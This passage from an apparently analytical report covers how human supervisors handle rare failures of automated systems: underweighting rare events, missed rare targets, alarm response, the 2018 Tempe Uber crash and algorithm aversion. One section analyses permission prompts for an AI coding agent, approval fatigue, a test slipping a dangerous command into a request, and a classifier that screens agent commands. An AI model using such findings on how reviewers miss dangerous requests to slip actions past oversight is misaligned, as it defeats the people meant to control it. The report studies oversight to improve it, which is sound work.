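*Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* raises another objection, which is that the two tasks differ in the information they give people as well as in how people get it. Someone who reads the odds knows every possible outcome, while someone pressing an unmarked button may not know that a large loss is possible until it happens. Most supervisors know that their system can fail, so the part of the gap that comes from this ignorance may not apply to them. Erev's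 experiment is more relevant here because its participants knew about the large loss and its probability from the start and still took more risks after a few trials.

Supervisors also decide repeatedly, instead of sampling first and choosing once. Camilleri and Newell (2011), cited by Barron and Ursino, compared the two designs and found strong underweighting only when people made repeated choices. If they are right, the dispute over sampling error in one-off choices matters less for supervision than it may seem.

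### Overestimating a rare event while neglecting it

Barron and Yechiam (2009) found people who neglected a rare loss even though they thought it more common than it was, in an experiment that Barron and Ursino describe. Twenty-four students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for sure and a 15 per cent chance of losing 20. They saw the results of both options after each choice, and everyone saw the same sequence, which contained exactly 15 large losses. From the 51st round on, they also estimated the chance of a large loss in the next round.

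The students estimated the chance of the loss at 27 per cent on average, though they had seen it in about 16 per cent of rounds. Yet they took the gamble in 80 per cent of those rounds. By their own average estimate, the gamble would lose 5.4 points a round and the safe option only 3. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated how often the loss occurred and chose as if they underweighted it, so the averages don't come from two different groups of people.

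People may draw on different memories when they estimate a probability than when they make a choice. When estimating, they may think of the losses, which stand out, and if they are unsure, their answers tend to move towards the middle of the scale. The same people may choose by recalling a few past rounds, most of which turned out fine. Barron and Ursino say they have no clear explanation for the difference.

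Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, found the same pattern in three further experiments and argue that it need not be inconsistent. Many of their participants seemed to think they could predict the sequence. Someone who believes this will gamble when a loss seems unlikely and play safe when one seems due.

An exaggerated example shows how this could produce both results. A person might think that a large loss has a 5 per cent chance in 75 rounds out of 100 and a 93 per cent chance in the other 25, which makes their average estimate 27 per cent. In the 75 rounds that seem safe, they expect to lose 1 point on average by gambling, so they gamble. In the other 25, they give up the 3 points instead. They therefore gamble 75 per cent of the time, and every choice agrees with what they believe about that round, but they are wrong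 to see a pattern in a random sequence.

Szollosi and colleagues also paid one group only for accurate estimates and gave them no choices to make. This group's estimates were closer to the true 15 per cent. But individuals differed a good deal, and the researchers warn that the group averages can misrepresent what any one person was doing.

These results complicate Manski's advice to ask people for their probabilities. A supervisor might put System B's failure rate at 3 per cent, three times the true rate, and still skip most of the checks. An employer who saw only the estimate would think the supervisor too cautious. The employer would learn more by recording an estimate for each run and comparing it with whether the supervisor checked that run. If the skipped runs are the ones the supervisor thought safe, the employer can find out whether the supervisor can tell which runs will fail.

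### When the rare outcome is also the worst

A serious failure is usually both the worst outcome a supervisor sees at work and one of the rarest. People tend to remember the best and worst outcomes of a series, which should partly offset the effect of small samples. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested the two effects together in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*. They had 250 students choose repeatedly between pictures of doors that led to gains or losses of points, and showed them the results for both doors after each choice.

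For one group, the rare outcomes were also the extreme ones. These students could lose 4 points for sure or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the experiment. In the second half of the session they took the gamble 79 per cent of the time. For the other group, the rare outcome was zero, which was not extreme. These students could win 36 points for sure or take a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of winning 40 and a 10 per cent chance of winning nothing. They took the gamble 91 per cent of the time.

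In both problems the rare outcome was the bad one, so people who neglected it would gamble. People gambled less when the rare outcome was also extreme, but still about four times out of five. The comparison is imperfect because one problem involved losses and the other gains. But a similar effect appeared when the rare outcome was good. Students chose a 10 per cent chance of the largest win more often than a 10 per cent chance of escaping a loss.

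Mason and colleagues reproduced the general pattern with a model in which people recall just three past outcomes and are somewhat more likely to recall an extreme one. To apply the same adjustment to System B, suppose failures are so memorable that each of the ten runs a supervisor recalls has a 5 per cent chance of being a failure, instead of 1 per cent. The chance of recalling no failure is then 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The supervisor now checks about 40 per cent of the time instead of 10, but still skips most of the checks that would be worth making. A failure that injured someone might stay in memory far longer than the loss of 40 points.

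### From buttons to automated systems

Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that most research in this area has people choose repeatedly between two options based on numbers. The experience of supervising an automated system is messier, and a failure may not be obvious.

In a set of experiments published in 2018, Chen and colleagues studied description and experience with an automated aid that helps people detect phishing, the use of fraudulent messages or websites to steal information. One such aid might be right 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, with each making only false alarms or only misses. The type of error affects what a user can learn. Without feedback, a user may never discover a miss, because a successful fraud looks like an honest message. Feedback lets the user count the errors and see which kind they are, while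 a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between the two kinds.

Errors aren't rare with either of these aids, however. Someone who remembered only the last ten cases would recall at least one error 65 per cent of the time with the 90 per cent reliable aid, and more than 99 per cent of the time with the other. An experiment with aids like these therefore couldn't show whether people neglect a failure rate of one in 100, and the case for System B still depends mainly on the experiments with gambles.

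People probably neglect rare failures even more when feedback is missing. Suppose the supervisor of System B hears about only half of its failures, because the others surface months later in another department. The system then seems to fail once in 200 runs instead of once in 100, and the chance that the last ten runs all look sound rises from 90 to 95 per cent.

A supervisor who abandons a system after an early failure sees no more of its runs, so they never find out that the failure was unusual. Barron and Ursino discuss this as the "hot stove" effect, after the idea that someone who has been burned stays away from the stove. A supervisor who keeps using the system and checks its runs still learns how they turned out, provided the checks are good enough to reveal failures. But people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence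 effect, and a supervisor who overlooks a failure will remember that run as a sound one.

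## Missing rare failures and ignoring alarms

A supervisor who checks a run can still miss a failure. The examples so far have treated *h*, the fraction of failures that a check catches, as fixed. But *h* falls when failures are rare (the low-prevalence effect), so checking a very reliable system may be worth even less than its failure rate suggests.

During live supervision, a supervisor has to notice failures that trigger no alarm and decide whether to act on the alarms that do sound. Most alarms about rare failures are false.

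### Rare targets in visual search

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when 10 per cent of images or fewer contain one.

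Training doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work, spread over nine months so that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in normal work than in the session. The cases were identical, so their difficulty can't explain the difference, but radiologists may have been more careful in the session because it felt like a test.

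Most laboratory studies use targets that appear in at least 2 per cent of images, which is more often than either System A or System B fails. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches by people playing a game. Players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15 per cent of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those 30 only 27 per cent of the time, but found items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches 92 per cent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

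If the same detection rates applied to the running example, a check on System A would save an average of 54 cents instead of $2, and a check on System B would save $18.40 instead of $20. But the players' detection rates depended on how often each kind of item appeared. If System B's failures come from ten different faults with a 0.1 per cent chance each, the supervisor might miss most of them, and a check would save only about $5.40, barely more than it costs.

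### Attention, threshold or decision weight

People might miss rare targets because their attention lapses, because they demand more evidence before reporting one, or because they underweight the chance that one is there. Signal detection theory helps distinguish the first two by measuring sensitivity (how well a person can tell targets from everything else) separately from how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target.

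*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting a target rose sharply (a standardised difference of 1.80). Their sensitivity did not reliably change (0.13), though it should have fallen if they had simply become worse at seeing targets. The true rise in the threshold is probably smaller than this average, because larger studies found smaller shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

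Eye-tracking can show whether a person saw something suspicious and dismissed it or never looked at it, which the threshold doesn't show. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete search, in which people answer "no target" without having inspected the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes people looking at fewer objects per image as targets become rarer. They seem to need more evidence before reporting a target and also to give up sooner. A person who has pressed the "no target" key many times in a row may also miss a target by pressing the key again out of habit.

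Giving up sooner may be sensible. The formula for the best cutoff, given at the start of this report, includes (1 − *p*)/*p*, so the cutoff should rise as failures become rare. The number of failures an ideal observer would miss also depends on how harmful a miss is. The table assumes a sensitivity of 2, meaning the average failure looks two standard deviations more suspicious than the average sound run.

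| Cost of errors | Failures missed when half of runs fail | Failures missed when 2% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| A miss and a false alarm cost the same | 16% | 83% |
| A miss costs $2,000 and a check costs $5 | Almost none | 2% |

An observer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should miss most of the rare failures, so a laboratory miss rate of 40 per cent isn't necessarily a mistake. It would be a serious mistake with the costs in the running example, but even an ideal observer would have to flag about half of the sound runs to keep misses down to 2 per cent.

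Some experiments have therefore varied what a target is worth as well as how often it appears. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when the rarer targets were worth more, frequency still had a stronger effect than reward. This could mean that people underweight rare targets that matter, or that the rewards weren't large enough to justify a longer search.

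In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people who learned after every image whether they had been right raised their thresholds more than people who got no feedback. Feedback in these tasks usually confirms that there was no target, which shows people how rare targets are. Much of the low-prevalence effect therefore seems to come from an accurate belief about rarity, which would raise the threshold even if the decision weight were undistorted.

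The probability weighting curve for stated probabilities can't explain the misses, because it overweights small chances and so predicts that people will search too hard. Underweighting rare events learned from experience would predict misses. But the pooled studies compare people's thresholds for reporting rare and common targets, and a higher threshold can be the right response when targets are rare. To show that people distort the probability, an experimenter would have to fix the costs of errors, make sure people know how rare the targets are, and compare their threshold with the best one.

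Supervisors often get no immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect in such jobs. When people had to spot road hazards or diseased blood cells, the effect appeared only if they had feedback. The mammography result suggests that it can still occur in ordinary clinical work.

### Automation complacency

A baggage X-ray stays on the screen until the screener moves on, but a supervisor monitoring a machine may have only a few seconds to notice a failure, possibly after hours with nothing to do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between screening and the older research on vigilance, in which people watched for signals that appeared only briefly. In both settings, people tend to miss a larger share of the signals when signals are rare.

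Automation complacency is researchers' term for inadequate monitoring of an automated system. After a fatal crash in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on complacency in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report cites evidence from air traffic control, aviation accidents and an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in which people monitored a simulated industrial system. According to the NTSB's summary, complacency is lower when the task is simple, and people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails.

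Both findings could occur even if supervisors behave sensibly. Someone with other work to do should spend less time watching a reliable machine, because each check takes time from that work and is less likely to catch a failure. Experimenters can separate the effects of workload and rarity by changing the number of other tasks while keeping the failure rate the same, or the reverse. But a supervisor who looks away more often as failures become rarer might be responding correctly to the lower rate. We can't call that a mistake without knowing how much harm a missed failure would do.

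### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the vehicle, and the operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system recognised that a collision was imminent. It then held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had built in to reduce false alarms and give the operator time to act. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator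 turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit her at 39 mph.

The operator spent 34 per cent of the vehicle's moving time on the public road looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

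The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test vehicles had travelled it about 50,000 times in all. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator who never looked up would meet one fatal failure in 50,000 trips, and that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. Watching the road would then be worth $200 a trip. But after 73 trips, an operator would have a 99.9 per cent chance of never having seen such a failure, so her experience would be almost the same as with a system that never failed.

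The record also shows that she responded promptly to a warning on a trip during which she often wasn't watching the road. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. A supervisor can rely on alarms instead of monitoring only if the system gives a warning whenever it is about to fail, and early enough to act on. In the crash, the warning came too late for anyone to respond.

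The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second operator from its test vehicles about five months earlier. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the video, although a review of some recordings had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. An operator tempted to watch a show therefore had little reason from experience to expect that the vehicle would hit someone or that Uber would notice them watching.

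In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the probable cause. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine trips, and that the word "complacency" places the fault in the person's mind. The objection has some force, as the NTSB also says that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But the operator began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., shortly before the vehicle entered the public road, so vigilance fading during that drive can't explain the decision to start the show.

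What she had learned from earlier trips might explain it. She may have thought a serious failure nearly impossible, or known that it was possible and given it too little weight. She may also have found the job so dull that she accepted a risk she understood. The investigators reconstructed where she was looking but did not establish what she thought the failure rate was, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right.

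### An alarm that is wrong 98 per cent of the time

Alarms spare the supervisor from constant watching, but an alarm for a rare failure is usually false even when the detector is good. Suppose an alarm on System A sounds for 95 per cent of failures and for 5 per cent of sound runs. In 100,000 runs, the average results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
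| Sound runs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true, or 1.9 per cent. Even so, the chance of failure is 1.9 per cent after an alarm, up from 0.1 per cent, and the expected loss rises from $2 to about $37. The $5 check, which wasn't worth making before, now saves about seven times its cost, though many supervisors would call such an alarm useless. When there is no alarm, the expected loss falls to about 11 cents.

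If the supervisor has also noticed something about the run, the alarm should change how much that evidence counts. Douer and Meyer's rule is to replace the original failure rate in the cutoff formula with the rate after an alarm or after silence. After an alarm on System A, the cutoff falls from 2.5 to 0.13, so the supervisor should skip the check only if the run looks clearly sound. After silence, the cutoff rises to 48.

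*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reviews studies in which people adjusted their cutoffs in this direction, but less than they should have. Douer and Meyer found a similar bias in their experiments. People who were poor at a classification task relied too little on advice from a much better system.

The alarm on System A is worth answering until it goes off in about 38 per cent of fault-free runs. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the supervisor should answer it unless that means neglecting work worth more than $37.

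### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Psychologists call this probability matching. According to Bartlett and McCarley, it appears when operators have no access to the raw data and so can't judge each alarm for themselves.

Matching is a poor strategy in that situation because the operator cannot tell which alarms are true. If 80 per cent of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad, an operator who answers every alarm is right 80 per cent of the time, while one who answers a random 80 per cent of them is right 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

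Matching does far more harm when a miss costs much more than a check. Here are the average costs over 100,000 runs of System A, assuming that a check always catches a failure:

| Policy | Checks | Failures caught | Cost of checks and uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Match (answer 1.9% of alarms) | 95 | About 2 | About $197,000 |
| Answer every alarm | 5,090 | 95 | $35,450 |
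| Check every run | 100,000 | 100 | $500,000 |

A supervisor who matches does hardly better than one who ignores the alarms. The table also shows that a supervisor who distrusts the alarm and checks every run would spend far more than the alarm's mistakes cost.

Matching differs from probability weighting. Whatever weight a supervisor gives to a 1.9 per cent chance of failure, the supervisor should answer all of these alarms if the weighted loss exceeds $5, and none otherwise. Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for losses gives 1.9 per cent a weight of about 0.06. If value is linear in money, the weighted loss is $119, compared with an expected loss of $37, and the supervisor answers every alarm. Someone who read the alarm's accuracy and weighted it in the usual way would have even more reason to respond.

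Reliance on small samples predicts that supervisors will usually ignore alarms that are rarely true. A supervisor who judged each alarm by the last ten would remember no true alarm 83 per cent of the time, and so would answer about 17 per cent of alarms. A supervisor who matched their response rate to the proportion of true alarms would answer far fewer. The two explanations therefore predict different response rates, but an experimenter would also have to look at individuals, because a group's average can look like matching even when nobody in it matches.

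Bartlett and McCarley tested matching against six other models in a task where people could see the raw data. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with advice from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time. They did much worse than someone who ideally combined the aid's advice with what they saw, and their results came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient models. The researchers caution that any strategy in which people tend to agree with the aid will shift their answers towards its advice, so the shift alone can't show how people decide.

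### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. This isn't always a mistake, because a supervisor who first assumed that most alarms were true should lower that estimate after seeing dozens of false ones. On System A, however, even a fully corrected estimate of 1.9 per cent justifies a check. The effect is harmful when it leads people to ignore alarms that are still worth answering.

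Permission requests from AI agents put people in a similar position. A coding agent that asks for approval before each risky kind of action in effect raises an alarm every time, and nearly all the actions are harmless. *Claude Code*, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files if the user has chosen manual review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a later figure of 97 per cent.

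A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. Users do reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans need changing more often. To measure whether people catch dangerous requests, someone has to know which requests are dangerous.

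Anthropic had a research vendor run such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which can review commands in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

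The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This drop is consistent with the cry-wolf effect, but also with tiredness or a difference between testers, since people who click through requests quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that separates these explanations, such as one that gives testers equally long sessions with different numbers of harmless requests.

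A higher threshold for rejecting requests probably isn't the whole explanation. If the testers had the sensitivity of 2 assumed earlier and rejected harmless requests 3 per cent of the time, as real users do with requests in general, they would have caught about 55 per cent of the dangerous commands. At the same 3 per cent rate, catching only 13.6 per cent implies a sensitivity of about 0.8, which is surprisingly low for commands that were clearly dangerous. Most likely, many of the testers didn't read the command. The 3 per cent comes from a different group of people, so the estimate of 0.8 is rough.

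The study has weaknesses that could bias the result either way. The testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, although not on what. They may also have been less careful because the project was made up and they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. And Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to let the classifier replace manual approval by default on several plans from August 2026.

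Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

Whether reflexive approval is a mistake depends partly on how long a request takes to read. If one request in 1,000 would cause a $2,000 loss, the expected loss is $2 per request. Spending 20 cents' worth of the user's time reading each request is then worthwhile if it catches at least one dangerous request in ten, but a thorough investigation that costs $5 is not. A quick look is therefore the rational response to most requests, and many of the testers may have approved the dangerous one without even a quick look.

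A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Users choose these settings deliberately, so a lapse of attention can't explain them. But the settings don't show whether users misjudge the danger or simply value the time they save.

The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 instead of 937. The classifier also makes dangerous commands rarer among those it lets through. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89 per cent of the dangerous ones, about one in 9,000 of the remaining commands is dangerous. A person reviewing those would be searching for something even rarer than a failure of System A.

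A person's time would be much better spent on the blocked requests. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in its employees' real use. At that rate, about 18 per cent of blocked requests would be dangerous. In practice, after a block the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

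## How people react after a visible failure

A supervisor who has skipped hundreds of checks may start checking every run after a single failure. Both behaviours can come from relying on a few remembered runs. For example, a supervisor who judges a system by its last ten runs skips checks while all ten are sound, then checks every run after a failure until that failure is no longer among the last ten.

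After the failure, System B's supervisor starts making checks they should have been making all along, while System A's supervisor makes ten needless checks, which waste about $30. A supervisor who keeps checking System A for the next 1,000 runs wastes about $3,000, more than the failure cost. Other supervisors stop using the system altogether, even when the alternative is worse.

### Algorithm aversion

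Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, especially after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people forecast real outcomes, such as how well MBA students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Some participants saw how a statistical model's earlier forecasts had turned out, and others did not. All of them then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's (usually their own) would determine their bonus.

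The largest study used the airline task. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the original data, gives these counts:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts and the results | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Overall, 57 per cent of people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43 per cent of those who had. These were separate groups, so the study doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds. But the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so seeing the model's results probably caused the difference.

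The model's forecasts were off by about four ranks on average and the participants' by about eight, so choosing the model would have earned participants an average of 49 cents instead of 30. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies that compared them.

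In the airline study, seeing the model's mistakes helped participants judge how often it was exactly right, but made their estimates of its average error worse. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was closer to the true figure of six. But people who had seen no forecasts estimated its average error at 5.1 ranks, close to the truth, and those who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated it at 6.5.

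This last group still thought, on average, that the model was more accurate than they were, since they estimated their own error at 8.3 ranks. Yet 58 per cent of them chose their own forecasts. Some of those people may have thought they were more accurate than the model, but Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly after seeing the model perform. A change in belief therefore explains only part of the reaction. Diminishing sensitivity to error does not seem to explain the rest, because participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast.

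The airline model got seven of every eight states wrong, so the experiment shows how people treat a forecaster that is often wrong. They may react differently to a machine that fails for the first time in 1,000 runs.

### Replications and other reasons to reject an algorithm

According to *Replication report resources*, the original airline study found an effect of about 14 percentage points, and the only published replication, by Jung and Seiter in 2021, found an effect of similar size. A general dislike of algorithms is less well established. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, did not find that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. This is compatible with the airline study, in which most people who had seen no forecasts chose the model.

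Longer experience may weaken the aversion. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, had people predict whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help available from an algorithm that was right 70 per cent of the time. With feedback after every round, people became better at judging their own ability, and their aversion fell. But Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, found that people with prior experience of decision aids trusted them less. Perhaps people need many rounds to learn how poor their own forecasts are, since ten rounds of seeing their own errors and the model's weren't enough in the airline study.

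People also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to a system's past failure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted every rejection of correct algorithmic advice as algorithm aversion, and found rates of 45.1 per cent in the general public and 44.4 per cent among respondents from the US Military Academy at West Point. As the paper acknowledges, some of these people may have rejected the advice because they were confident in their first answer.

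Others may be protecting their reputation. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who have some private information and also see an algorithm's forecast. The less skilled workers would do best to follow the algorithm, but always following it would reveal that they have little to add, so they sometimes override it. A supervisor whose job depends on seeming useful might use a visible failure as an excuse to override the system. Reputation can't easily explain the airline study, where online participants had no employer to impress.

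### Trained experts and severe errors

*Training and AI Aversion* describes an experiment that compared trained experts with people who had equal experience of a prediction task but no training. The experts were slightly more willing to use AI advice, but they also reacted more strongly to single results, even though an expert should know that good forecasters sometimes miss. They relied on the AI less after seeing it do badly and more after it outperformed them. In follow-up studies, the drop in reliance after bad results was more pronounced, and the effect spread to unrelated tasks. Some of the sensitivity could be skill, if experts can tell a revealing mistake from an unlucky one. The spread to unrelated tasks is harder to defend, because an error in one task is usually weak evidence about performance in another.

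Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied which kinds of mistake damage trust most. They asked 364 people to imagine working with an AI image classifier, either as a military operator looking for security risks or as a social media moderator protecting children. Everyone saw 14 images, and for most participants the classifier made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and whether it came first, last or at a random point, and asked people to rate their trust from 1 to 5.

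Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups that saw severe mistakes and 3.27 in the groups that saw mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. Trust fell mainly in the military scenario, where a severe final mistake lowered it by 0.85 points compared with a classifier that made no mistakes. In the social media scenario, none of the differences were significant.

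Some of these results are fragile. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the extra damage from a mistake that was both severe and late was no longer significant (p = 0.08). They also report an effect size of 0.04 for severity, but their test statistic implies about 0.01, which is small. They measured trust rather than reliance, so someone who rates a classifier at 2.7 might still go on using it.

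Even so, severity can be a good reason for caution, because it affects *L*, the loss from an uncaught failure in the cost rule. If a supervisor learns from a failure of System A that the loss is $6,000 and not $2,000, the expected loss rises from $2 to $6 a run and a $5 check becomes worthwhile, even if the failure rate hasn't changed. One participant wrote of the classifier, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That complaint would be reasonable if the participant hadn't realised how bad a mistake could be, but a supervisor who already knew the cost of a failure learns nothing about *L* by seeing one.

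The effect of timing is harder to justify. If the classifier's error rate is constant, a mistake on the last image is as informative as one on the first. A late mistake deserves more weight only if the system may have changed between the first image and the last.

### Why one failure can count for so much

At least four mechanisms could make a supervisor check more after a failure. The supervisor may give recent runs more weight than older ones, in which case the caution should fade after a few successful runs. Or the failure may come to mind easily because it was vivid. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, so the supervisor may overestimate the failure rate while the memory stays fresh.

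Strong fear can also make people respond to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In the electric-shock question described earlier, for example, people's answers depended little on how likely the shock was. A frightened supervisor might want to check every run of System A despite knowing that it fails once in 1,000 runs.

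Finally, the supervisor may have revised their belief about the system because the failure is evidence. These explanations predict different things:

| Why the supervisor checks more | Their own estimate of the failure rate | What should reduce the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Recent runs count for more | Rises, then soon falls back | A few sound runs |
| The failure is easy to recall | Stays too high while the memory is vivid | Reading a full log of past runs |
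| The outcome is too frightening | May not change | Reducing the harm, more than the failure rate |
| The failure changed their belief | Rises in line with the evidence | Enough sound runs to outweigh the failure |

An employer could therefore learn a lot by asking for the supervisor's estimate and watching how long the extra checks last. But several mechanisms may operate at once. A supervisor who has just seen a patient injured could have a vivid memory, a strong fear and a well-founded new belief.

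The immediate reaction can also be the opposite. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev reported in 2015 that after a rare event, people may act for the next few trials as if it had become less likely. This fits the finding that many people look for patterns in random sequences, because someone who thinks failures come at intervals will feel safest just after one. An employer who watched only the first few runs after a failure might conclude that the supervisor hadn't reacted.

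### A proportionate reaction to a failure of System A

Pooling old and new runs, as with System A's brochure, shows how much a failure should change the supervisor's belief. Suppose the supervisor's knowledge of System A is worth 1,000 past runs with one failure, which statisticians write as a Beta(1, 999) prior. After some new runs, the estimate becomes

(1 + new failures) / (1,000 + new runs).

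A $5 check is worth making when the estimate exceeds 0.0025. After 100 new runs, the possibilities are:

| Failures in 100 new runs | Estimated failure rate | Expected loss per run | Worth a $5 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0009 | $1.82 | No |
| 1 | 0.0018 | $3.64 | No |
| 2 | 0.0027 | $5.45 | Yes |

One failure should double the supervisor's estimate of the failure rate compared with a clean record, but it shouldn't change what the supervisor does. If System A's true failure rate is one in 1,000, about one in ten stretches of 100 runs will contain a failure, so seeing one is not very surprising. Only about one in 200 stretches will contain two or more. After two failures, the supervisor should start checking, and should stop once another 100 runs without a failure have brought the estimate back to 0.0025.

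The right reaction depends heavily on how much evidence the supervisor already had. If the same initial estimate of 0.001 had rested on evidence worth only 100 runs, one failure in the next 100 runs would raise it to 0.0055, and checking would immediately be worthwhile. If it had rested on 10,000 runs, one failure would raise it to only 0.0011, and justifying a check would take 16 failures in those 100 runs. A strong reaction to one failure may therefore be reasonable for a new user but is probably an overreaction for a veteran.

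The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a software update has made System A as unreliable as System B. If the first run after the update fails, that chance should rise to about 34 per cent, because System B is ten times as likely to fail. The expected loss is then about $8.20, so a check is worthwhile after a single failure.

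These figures help separate learning from overreaction. Suppose a supervisor starts with the Beta(1, 999) belief, sees one failure in 100 runs and then checks every run. If they now put the failure rate at about 0.2 per cent, they have learned the right amount, and the checking must come from the decision weight or from how they value the loss. If they put the rate at 2 per cent, they have overestimated it, since it would take 21 failures in those 100 runs to support that figure. But they might have a reason the formula leaves out, such as the update, so an employer should ask before correcting them.

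### How safe an automated car should be

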